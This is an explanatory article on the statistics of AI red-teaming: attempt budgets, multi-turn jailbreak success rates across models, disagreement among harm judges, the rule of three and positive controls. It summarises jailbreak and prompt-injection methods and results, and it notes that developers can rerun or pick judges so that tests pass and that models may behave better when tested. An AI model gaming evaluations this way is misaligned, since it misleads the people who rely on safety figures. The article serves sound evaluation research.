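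Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how many responses each could use per goal. On Vicuna, another small model, a method that rewrites the request scored 64 per cent with up to 25 responses, while a method called DeepInception scored 32 per cent with one. When each could use up to five, rewriting scored 16 per cent and DeepInception scored 66 per cent. The number of responses may not explain the whole change, because rewriting also went from five starting points to one, and the researchers did not repeat the runs.

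### Single prompts and whole conversations

Attackers can also use extra attempts to respond to a model's previous answers. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report published in May by the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download. They tried 2,006 single prompts on each model and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt during a conversation. Success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent for multi-turn attacks.

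| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

The models ranked very differently on single prompts and in multi-turn conversations. On single prompts, the attack success rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off was within a tenth of a percentage point of the rate for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In conversations, attacks succeeded most often against Grok and least often against Nova 2 Lite, out of all 15 models. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its multi-turn rate, so a buyer would need to know the setting as well as the model.

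The differences between the single-prompt and multi-turn rates in the table reflect more than persistence. Extra attempts at the same goals could lower an attacker's success rate only by chance, but all three Nova models had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points below their single-prompt rates. The two tests also used different prompts and styles of attack, so they measure different quantities. GPT-5.4's ninefold rise therefore combines the effect of persistence with the effect of a different test. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a buyer cannot rely on a single-prompt ranking to predict how models will compare in conversation.

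Cisco sells AI security. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), the findings are meant to inform the company's AI Defense product, and the report calls for protection outside the model, which is the kind of product Cisco sells. Cisco's team also chose the prompts, partly for their high success rates, and used its own process to decide which attacks had succeeded. Conley and Chang acknowledge that the rates describe this set of attacks and not how often such failures occur in the world. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to want somebody else to repeat the tests, but it does not explain the Nova results, which contradict the claim that success rates climbed sharply for every model. SiliconANGLE still opened its article with that claim.

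### Stopping at the first success

If a tester keeps trying until an attempt succeeds and publishes only that attempt, readers cannot calculate the success rate. Deciding when to stop by looking at the results so far is called optional stopping. The tester will need 100 attempts on average if a chatbot discloses a prescription in 1 per cent of attempts, or 1,000 if the rate is 0.1 per cent. The published transcript could look the same in both cases, even though one chatbot discloses prescriptions ten times as often as the other.

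Publishing the number of tries helps, but readers can still overestimate the success rate if they average the results of different testers. Suppose many testers attack the 1 per cent chatbot, and each stops at the first disclosure and reports one success divided by the number of tries. A few succeed early by chance and report a third or a tenth. The average of all the reported rates is about 4.7 per cent, more than four times the true rate. Dividing the total number of successes by the total number of tries gives an estimate of about 1 per cent.

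Developers can also exploit repeated attempts, by rerunning a test until the system passes. Suppose a chatbot discloses prescriptions in 3 per cent of test conversations, and the pharmacy tests it in batches of 50 conversations until a batch produces no disclosures. Each batch has a 22 per cent chance of producing none, so the pharmacy has a 71 per cent chance of getting a clean batch to publish within five tries. The formula is the same one that gives a critic's chance of at least one successful attack, with a clean batch counted as the success.

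Stopping early can be legitimate. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes sequential analysis, a branch of statistics in which researchers decide how much data to collect as results come in. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of 99 refusals followed by one disclosure is (1 − p)^99 × p, whether the tester planned 100 attempts or planned to stop at the first success. A Bayesian analysis combines that probability with a prior belief about p, so it gives the same answer under both plans. It must still include the 99 refusals, and it assumes that the order of the attempts carries no information, which is doubtful when a human tester chooses each prompt based on the last response. Other methods let a tester check after every result if the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make model testing more efficient,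 treats such a rule as necessary for reliable early stopping.

### Attackers get many tries too

A best-of-k figure is still valid. Feng and colleagues argue that attackers can automate thousands of attempts and need only one to work, so a rate based on one try understates the risk they pose. This is right for attackers with the tools and time to do so, and a developer who quotes the single-try rate gives a misleading impression of the risk from them.

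A red-teaming study has to state the number of attempts, k, and that number has to be realistic. If the pharmacy locks an account after ten suspicious requests, a thief with one account and a 1 per cent chance per try has a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A thief who can open 40 accounts gets 400 tries and a 98 per cent chance. Which figure matters depends on how hard it is to open an account, which can't be learned by prompting the chatbot. The thief must also be able to recognise a success. If the chatbot sometimes invents prescriptions, a thief with hundreds of responses may not know which ones are real. A large k also gives the judge scoring the responses more chances to mistake an invented prescription for a real one.

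Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of success against budget, along with the stopping rule. Some developers already publish points on such a curve. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. With added safeguards, the figure for 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment it was zero. A VentureBeat comparison found that by May 2026 Anthropic was giving prompt-injection rates at several budgets for its newer Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. The pharmacy could look up the rate for ten tries or 100 in Anthropic's figures, depending on the thief it had in mind, but it could not work out either rate from a single score.

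## How a response is judged harmful

A filter that searches for refusals can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. If a stranger asks a pharmacy's chatbot what medication his neighbour takes, and it replies, "I can't discuss her warfarin with you," the filter will find "I can't" and record a failed attack, even though the reply reveals that she takes warfarin. If the chatbot tells him to ask at the counter instead, the filter will find no refusal and record a successful attack, even though he has learned nothing about her medication. Other kinds of judge might get both cases right, but they make different mistakes.

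### Four kinds of judge

Word matching is the cheapest method. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a list of 37 phrases from an earlier study. A response that contains any of them counts as a refusal. The phrases include obvious ones such as "I'm sorry", but also "never" and "is not", so a response that disclosed a prescription and added that the drug is not aspirin would count as a refusal. Word matching always gives the same result for the same response, but it only checks whether certain words appear.

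A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. Classifiers differ in the text they read and the criteria they apply. Meta's Llama Guard 3 reads the request and the response and labels the text safe or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. OpenAI's Moderation service scores the response without the request and has no category for misinformation.

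Testers can also have a general-purpose language model grade the response using written instructions. These range from a single line asking for a harm score between 1 and 5 to a rubric with many rules. With a one-line instruction, the grading model's training largely determines what counts as harm.

Human experts can answer questions that the other judges handle badly, such as whether a dose would hurt a patient. They are slow and expensive, and they may disagree with one another.

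### Compliance and consequence

A judge can check whether the model did what the request asked, which Wan and colleagues call instruction compliance, or whether the output could cause harm, which they call harmful consequence. The two checks often give different results. Suppose a stranger asks a pharmacy's chatbot what a customer has been prescribed. If the chatbot invents a prescription, it has complied with the request but disclosed nothing. A refusal that mentions the customer's warfarin still does harm.

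A single developer may use several criteria. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores one set of tests by whether the model's responses and actions were allowed under the company's safety policies. For a fixed set of jailbreaks, it reports the share of attacks in which the model refused to provide unsafe assistance. For attackers who adapt over a conversation, the score depends on whether a response could meaningfully facilitate harm. These scores measure different things, so readers can't compare them directly. OpenAI also warns that its policies and graders change, so scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones.

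### Where the definitions come from

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers to see how researchers decide what counts as harmful. Only five papers developed their own definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the model that judged the responses, and 23 gave none. (Some papers did more than one of these.) Yet 66 papers reported an attack success rate. To judge responses, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used language models, 14 used refusal matching and 13 used people.

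The review covers papers from major academic venues that describe their work as red-teaming, as of June 2025, so it may miss industry reports, preprints and jailbreak studies that use other terms. In the papers it covers, researchers who choose a familiar classifier usually also adopt someone else's definition of harm, often without stating it.

### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by scoring the same responses with different judges. They sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench to two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, using two attacks. One, GCG, adds a string of characters to the request, and the other alters the model itself to suppress refusals. This produced 2,080 responses. Wan labelled the 1,040 that came from GCG and judged 48 of those attacks successful.

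| Judge | Llama 2 success rate | Llama 3 success rate | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score of 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
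| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scores of 0–10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, and both extremes were for Llama 3. Llama 2 looked more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 when the HarmBench classifier judged the responses, but less than half as vulnerable when OpenAI Moderation did. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

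The two judges went wrong for different reasons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels did not count as successes, and 32 of these contained refusal phrases. Most were refusals to help make bombs or other weapons, so the service apparently flagged them because of their subject.

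Statistical tests would not have revealed this error. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the HarmBench gap between the models was no longer significant, but the OpenAI Moderation gap remained significant even though it came mostly from misread refusals.

A judge can also match the human annotator's total while flagging different responses. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale flagged 48 responses, as many as the human annotator, but only 32 were the same ones. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when successes are rare. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the human labels on 95 per cent of responses, whereas OpenAI Moderation agreed on 92 per cent and found only 13 of the 48 successes.

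The success rate also depended on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. On the 1–5 scale, the rate was 4.6 per cent when every score of 3 or more counted as a success, and 1.3 per cent when only the maximum score counted, as in some papers. The cutoff hardly changed the rate on the 0–10 scale, because most of that judge's scores were close to 0 or 10.

Large differences remained whichever judge was used. Under all eight judges, the attack that suppresses refusals scored at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG. The choice of judge is most likely to mislead people comparing systems with similar rates, as buyers of leading models often do.

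One person did all the labelling in the study, under a guideline written after a pilot round, and Wan and colleagues call the labels a reference point rather than the truth. The guideline mixes compliance and consequence, since harmful steps for weapons or hacking count even if they would not work, while fake news counts only if it could plausibly do harm. The two models date from 2023 and 2024, all the requests were in English and from one dataset, and GPT-4o was the only general-purpose model used as a judge. Llama Guard 3 ran without the list of hazards in its official instructions. The sizes of these errors may therefore be quite different for current models and judges, but one clear case is enough to show that changing the judge can reverse a ranking.

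### How a judge's errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags as harmful. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful. Measuring either rate requires a definition of harm to check the judge against.

Let α be the true success rate, with one response per goal. A share α of the responses is harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share, 1 − α, is harmless, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. The expected measured rate is the sum:

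measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still make one look safer. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent.

Half of each system's responses are actually harmful. On the first system, the judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.90 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.30, so the share of responses it labels harmful is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. On the second, its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the share is 0.46. The judge makes 20 mistakes per 100 responses on both systems, but most are false alarms on the first and misses on the second.

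Differences like this occur in practice. In Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier detected 17 of 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. The attack method can also affect judges' accuracy, because some jailbreaks produce garbled or invented text that judges mistake for a successful attack.

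When the true rate is low, false alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot discloses a prescription in 6 of 200 conversations, a true rate of 3 per cent, and the judge catches 90 per cent of disclosures but also flags 5 per cent of harmless conversations. The expected measured rate is 0.90 × 3 + 0.05 × 97, or about 7.6 per cent. If the pharmacy fixed the fault completely, the expected measured rate would still be 5 per cent.

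The pharmacy can correct for this by rearranging the formula, subtracting FPR from the measured rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. This gives 3 per cent again. But the correction is accurate only if the error rates are. An analyst who believed the false positive rate was 7 per cent rather than 5 would conclude that the true rate was about 0.7 per cent. If TPR and FPR are equal, the measured rate is the same whatever the true rate is, so no correction is possible.

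### False alarms over many attempts

Repeated attempts raise the chance of a false alarm as well as a real success. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless responses, with each error independent of the others, 50 tries per customer will produce at least one false alarm for about 40 per cent of customers, even if the chatbot never discloses anything.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports this problem in an audit of attacks on four open models. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each request. People reviewed 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged and rated only 1,437 of them, about 22 per cent, as harmful. On one small model, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

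Four other judges did little better than chance on the labelled responses. This result is much worse than Wan and colleagues', and the choice of responses probably explains much of the difference. All eight of Wan and colleagues' judges agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were failures, and such easy cases raise a judge's measured accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* contains only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, so it leaves out most easy refusals. Its accuracy figures apply to suspicious-looking responses and would understate a judge's accuracy on a whole test. It also leaves out harmful responses that the first judge missed, so its corrected success rates account only for false alarms.

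### Choosing a judge to get a result

A developer who wanted Llama 3 to look safe could have reported 1.9 per cent using the HarmBench classifier, while a critic could have reported 7.7 per cent for the same responses using OpenAI Moderation. Both could have done so with an established judge, without altering responses or hiding prompts. A team may also choose a judge this way without meaning to mislead, because it sincerely prefers the one whose verdicts match its expectations.

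The choice of judge can change the reported success rate by much more than a factor of four. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges on 596 responses with human labels. A dedicated classifier caught 97 per cent of the harmful responses, while three language models caught between 6 and 65 per cent. With false alarms included, the classifier would report about 117 successes for every 100 found by the human labellers, and the least sensitive language model would report no more than about 8. Adding a refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful response flipped the language models' verdicts 39 to 88 per cent of the time. A model that habitually apologises before complying could therefore look much safer than it is.

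Evidence from social science suggests how much a determined researcher could distort results. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 tasks in which researchers label texts, for example by political ideology, using 18 language models to do the labelling. By choosing the model and the wording of its instructions, they could produce a statistically significant effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. They could also reverse the direction of 68.3 per cent of the real effects. Even with no intention to mislead, the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of hypotheses. These percentages don't apply to red-teaming, because red-teamers usually report a rate rather than test a hypothesis, but they have the same freedom to choose the labelling model and its instructions.

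Using several judges makes it harder to pick one that gives favourable results. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, reports results under more than one judge because their verdicts on the same responses were only moderately correlated. However, agreement among judges is limited evidence that their verdicts are correct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request but contradicted the human labels, perhaps because they share weaknesses.

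A developer's own definition of harm can also affect the figure it publicises. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* announced a 65 to 80 per cent reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted, as measured against its own guides. Clinicians who compared responses found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired ones. The difference can't be attributed to the judges alone, because the first result came from recent user traffic and a comparison with an earlier GPT-5, while the second came from difficult conversations and a comparison with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI published both results but put the larger one at the top of the page.

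### When experts disagree about harm

Human labels have served as the standard so far, but people also disagree with one another. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts in the middle and upper part of the range, where a cutoff for harm is likely to fall. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings and more educated people lower ones, though personal traits alone explained only about 2 per cent of the variation.

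Some of the variation probably comes from inconsistency rather than principle. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed the same data and found that ratings differed by up to 100 points between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Both results concern prompts, and responses may be easier or harder to rate.

Trained professionals don't necessarily agree when they rate chatbot responses. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. Responses about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

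The psychiatrists disagreed most over whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 92 per cent of the responses a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy, and gave scores of 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, the first psychiatrist would fail at least 92 per cent of the responses and the second almost none. Averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither holds. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would resolve the disagreement, since one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible view of good care. The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, and each rated every response once, so it cannot measure how consistent each one was.

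Other studies have found more agreement, even on similar subjects. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), experienced clinicians who used a shared rubric reached a consensus, and a language model matched it in the vast majority of cases. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among human raters who used criteria developed with clinicians to judge responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. Those raters were not specialists, so their agreement may mean only that the criteria were clear. A precise rubric can get raters to apply a standard the same way, but people still have to decide which standard to use.

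Percentages of agreement can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a response was desirable. If two clinicians each approved 80 per cent of responses at random, they would agree 68 per cent of the time.

A human reviewer can determine whether a judge mistook a refusal for a success, or whether a supposed fake news story was an obvious joke. The pharmacy can compare a disclosed prescription with its records. Reviewers can also label a sample of responses from each system and attack to estimate the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for the correction formula, as long as the sample includes responses that the judge did not flag.

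Other questions depend on what the checker knows. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about an unfamiliar country. Judging whether instructions for making something dangerous would work may require a specialist or even a physical test, like those US government investigators have used.

When two standards of harm are both defensible, no check can determine which is correct. A tester can report the rate of harmful responses under each standard, so that readers who prefer the stricter one can find the figure that applies.

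## What a test that finds no failures can show

A clean result, meaning a test in which nobody observed any harmful behaviour, puts an upper limit on how often the system can plausibly fail, and the limit is easy to calculate. Kaur thinks it is an overreaction to treat such a result as worth very little, even though it can't prove that the system will never fail. A pharmacy's chatbot that has refused every request for a stranger's prescription, however many there were, might still disclose one in the next conversation, and a single genuine transcript of a disclosure would prove that it can.

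### The rule of three

If each conversation independently leads to a disclosure with probability p, the chance of a clean result in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

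If a model refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate of 3/520, or 0.58 per cent. The exact formula gives 0.57 per cent, or about one failure in 174 requests.

Doctors have used the rule of three for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advised surgeons to remember it when they read about a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster themselves. A surgeon whose first 100 patients all survived an operation cannot rule out a death rate of 3 per cent.

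The bound does not mean that there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 0.57 per cent. To calculate that chance, the pharmacy would also need a prior belief about the rate, based for example on how earlier versions behaved. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such information openly, and warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can lead to worse decisions when used in later calculations. If the pharmacy multiplied 0.57 per cent by 10,000 conversations a month, it would expect 57 disclosures and might keep a telephone service that makes 20 instead of using the chatbot, even though the test result is also compatible with the chatbot making none. If the pharmacy compared chatbots by their upper bounds, a new one with 100 clean trials would look ten times as dangerous as an old one with 1,000, only because the pharmacy had tested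 it less.

### How often a flawed system passes

A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 59 per cent chance (0.999^520) of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Kaur calls this false certification. If ten developers each ran such a test on a system with this failure rate, about six could truthfully report no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
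|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The percentages are the chances that a test finds no failures. Testers need about 2,995 trials to bring that chance below 5 per cent for a system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. For a system that fails on average once in 100 trials, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight sets are at least that large.

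Comparing two systems' failure rates takes more trials than putting an upper limit on one system's rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they have a 23 per cent chance. A developer could therefore have good evidence that its new model rarely fails, but almost none that it fails less often than the old one.

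### Weighing a clean result against a failure

Kaur also asks how far a result should change somebody's mind. Suppose the pharmacy thinks its chatbot discloses prescriptions in either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of conversations. The chance of finding no disclosures in 520 conversations is 0.54 per cent at the higher rate and 7.4 per cent at the lower one. The result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so the pharmacy should multiply its odds in favour of that rate by 14, a factor called the likelihood ratio.

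For one failure in 520 trials, the calculation is the same except that the failure is twice as likely at the higher rate. The table shows likelihood ratios for several pairs of rates, calculated with Kaur's formulas.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 13.7 for the lower rate | 6.8 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 3.7 for the lower rate | 1.8 for the lower rate |
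| 0.2% or 0.1% | 1.7 for the lower rate | 1.2 for the higher rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 1.3 for the lower rate | 1.5 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 1.03 for the lower rate | 1.9 for the higher rate |

The clean result is stronger evidence than the single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13 per cent, or 1 in 750. Below that, the single failure is stronger evidence. As harm becomes rarer, the clean result's likelihood ratio approaches 1, which is no evidence, while the single failure's ratio approaches 2.

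Kaur says that a clean result outweighs a failure in the first case, but in the top two rows the results don't conflict. A chatbot with a 1 per cent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 conversations, so a single failure also suggests a lower rate. The two results conflict, with the clean one stronger, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent. All these ratios concern how often the system fails. If the question is whether it can fail at all, one reproduced failure nearly settles it and a clean result hardly matters.

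Very rare harms are hard to test for because they require so many trials. Suppose testers are comparing two possible failure rates, one half the other. To double the odds in favour of the lower rate, they need about 1.4/p clean trials (trials with no failure), where p is the higher rate. That is 138 trials at 1 per cent, 13,862 at 0.01 per cent and 138,629 at 0.001 per cent. Kaur defines an "evidential ceiling" as the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget, which she sets at 100,000 independent trials. Within that budget, no clean result can double the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

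Doubling the odds that a model is safe is a modest aim. Kaur bases the required shift on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials at a failure rate of 1 per cent, but 92,097 at 0.01 per cent. For rarer harms, she recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence.

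Kaur works for APIsec Research Labs, a commercial laboratory, but anyone can check her argument with a calculator. She says that the mathematics is elementary and that the central formula dates from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, because developers publish few usable estimates. The comparison rate is also a choice. If the pharmacy compared 1 per cent with 0.1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, the same clean result would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 110 instead of 14.

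The budget of 100,000 trials is an assumption too, and at least one developer has exceeded it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four of OpenAI's releases. But even a million trials would only move Kaur's boundary to about 1 in 720,000. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. Its chance of appearing is about 10 per cent.

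### What counts as one trial

All these formulas assume independent trials, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. If a chatbot refuses to tell a man claiming to be Mrs Jones's husband what medication she takes, it will probably also refuse a man claiming to be Mrs Smith's husband, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar prompts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a family. If ρ is 0, two prompts from the same family are no more likely to give the same result than any other two, and if ρ is 1, every prompt in a family gives the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of trials.

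Suppose the pharmacy's 520 prompts consist of ten versions of each of 52 templates, and ρ, the correlation between results within a template, is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so the 520 prompts give as much information as about 274 independent ones. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.1 per cent instead of 0.57. If ρ is 1, the prompts count as only 52 trials and the bound is about 5.6 per cent. Kaur cautions that putting the effective number of prompts into the rule of three gives only a rough answer, and recommends a model that lets the failure rate vary between families of prompts.

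When a test finds no failures, every result is the same, so testers cannot measure the correlation ρ from it. They have to take an estimate from an earlier test or from a similar system that does fail.

Testers also have to decide whether a trial is a prompt or a response. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2 per cent of prompts, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total was between 4 and 20, or 0.2 to 1.2 per cent of responses. Customers receive one response at a time, so the rate per response is the one that matters to them.

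The correction is largest for human experts who adapt their attacks. Suppose an expert spends a day sending the pharmacy's chatbot 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, and never gets a prescription. If the messages counted as 100 trials, the upper bound would be about 3 per cent. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, because the expert may have spent all day pursuing one bad idea. A second trial would have to start fresh, with a different tester or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

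If one campaign finds no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that such a campaign would find one is 95 per cent. After five independent campaigns with no failures, the bound is still 45 per cent. These bounds are much higher than the 0.57 per cent from a fixed list of prompts, but they apply to the success rate of a skilled attacker with a day to work, which the list does not measure.

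### Could the test have found the flaw?

A few expert campaigns can still provide strong evidence if they nearly always break unsafe systems and seldom break safe ones, a property Kaur calls discrimination. Suppose a campaign would break 90 per cent of chatbots with a serious flaw and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. It would fail to break 10 per cent of the flawed chatbots and 90 per cent of the acceptable ones, so a single unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely if the chatbot is acceptable as if it is flawed. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to provide as much evidence that a chatbot's failure rate is 0.05 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

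Now suppose the testers receive a staff login that lets them extract prescriptions from 90 per cent of flawed chatbots and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. A clean campaign is then only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable chatbot as with a flawed one. Even five clean campaigns give a factor of only 7.6, which is weaker evidence than one clean campaign without the login. If the success rate were 90 per cent for both kinds of chatbot, a clean result would provide no evidence either way. The attack success rate against flawed chatbots is 90 per cent in all these cases, so that rate alone does not show how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Kaur invented these percentages as an illustration.

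To measure how often testers succeed against flawed systems, they need a positive control, which is a system known to have the flaw. The pharmacy could plant a weakness in a copy of its chatbot and have several testers attack it without telling them about the weakness. If nine out of ten find it, a clean result on the real chatbot is informative. If only one in ten does, a clean result is at most about 1.1 times as likely from an acceptable chatbot as from a flawed one. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build systems with known flaws but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

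Medical reviewers apply the same reasoning to drug trials. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients.

A judge that misses successful attacks also makes a test less sensitive. The HarmBench classifier detected only 56 per cent of the successful attacks in Wan and colleagues' data. If it missed failures at the same rate in a 520-prompt test and flagged none, the upper bound on the true failure rate would be about 1 per cent instead of 0.57 per cent.

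A positive control has limits because a planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one, and a model that recognises tests may behave better than the control did. The success rate against acceptable systems is even harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a system is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for that rate, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

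### Forecasting rare failures

Kaur's boundary applies to tests that record only whether each response is a failure. Researchers have tried to avoid it by getting more information from each prompt. A model that refuses a request might comply once in 1,000 tries or once in a billion, and a single refusal doesn't show which.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured how likely each prompt was to produce a particular harmful response. For most of their tests, they calculated the probability of one specific answer from the model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of responses. They then took the ten highest probabilities in a test set and transformed them using −log(−log p). The transformed values tended to lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of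 their rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast of how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set is to produce the harmful response.

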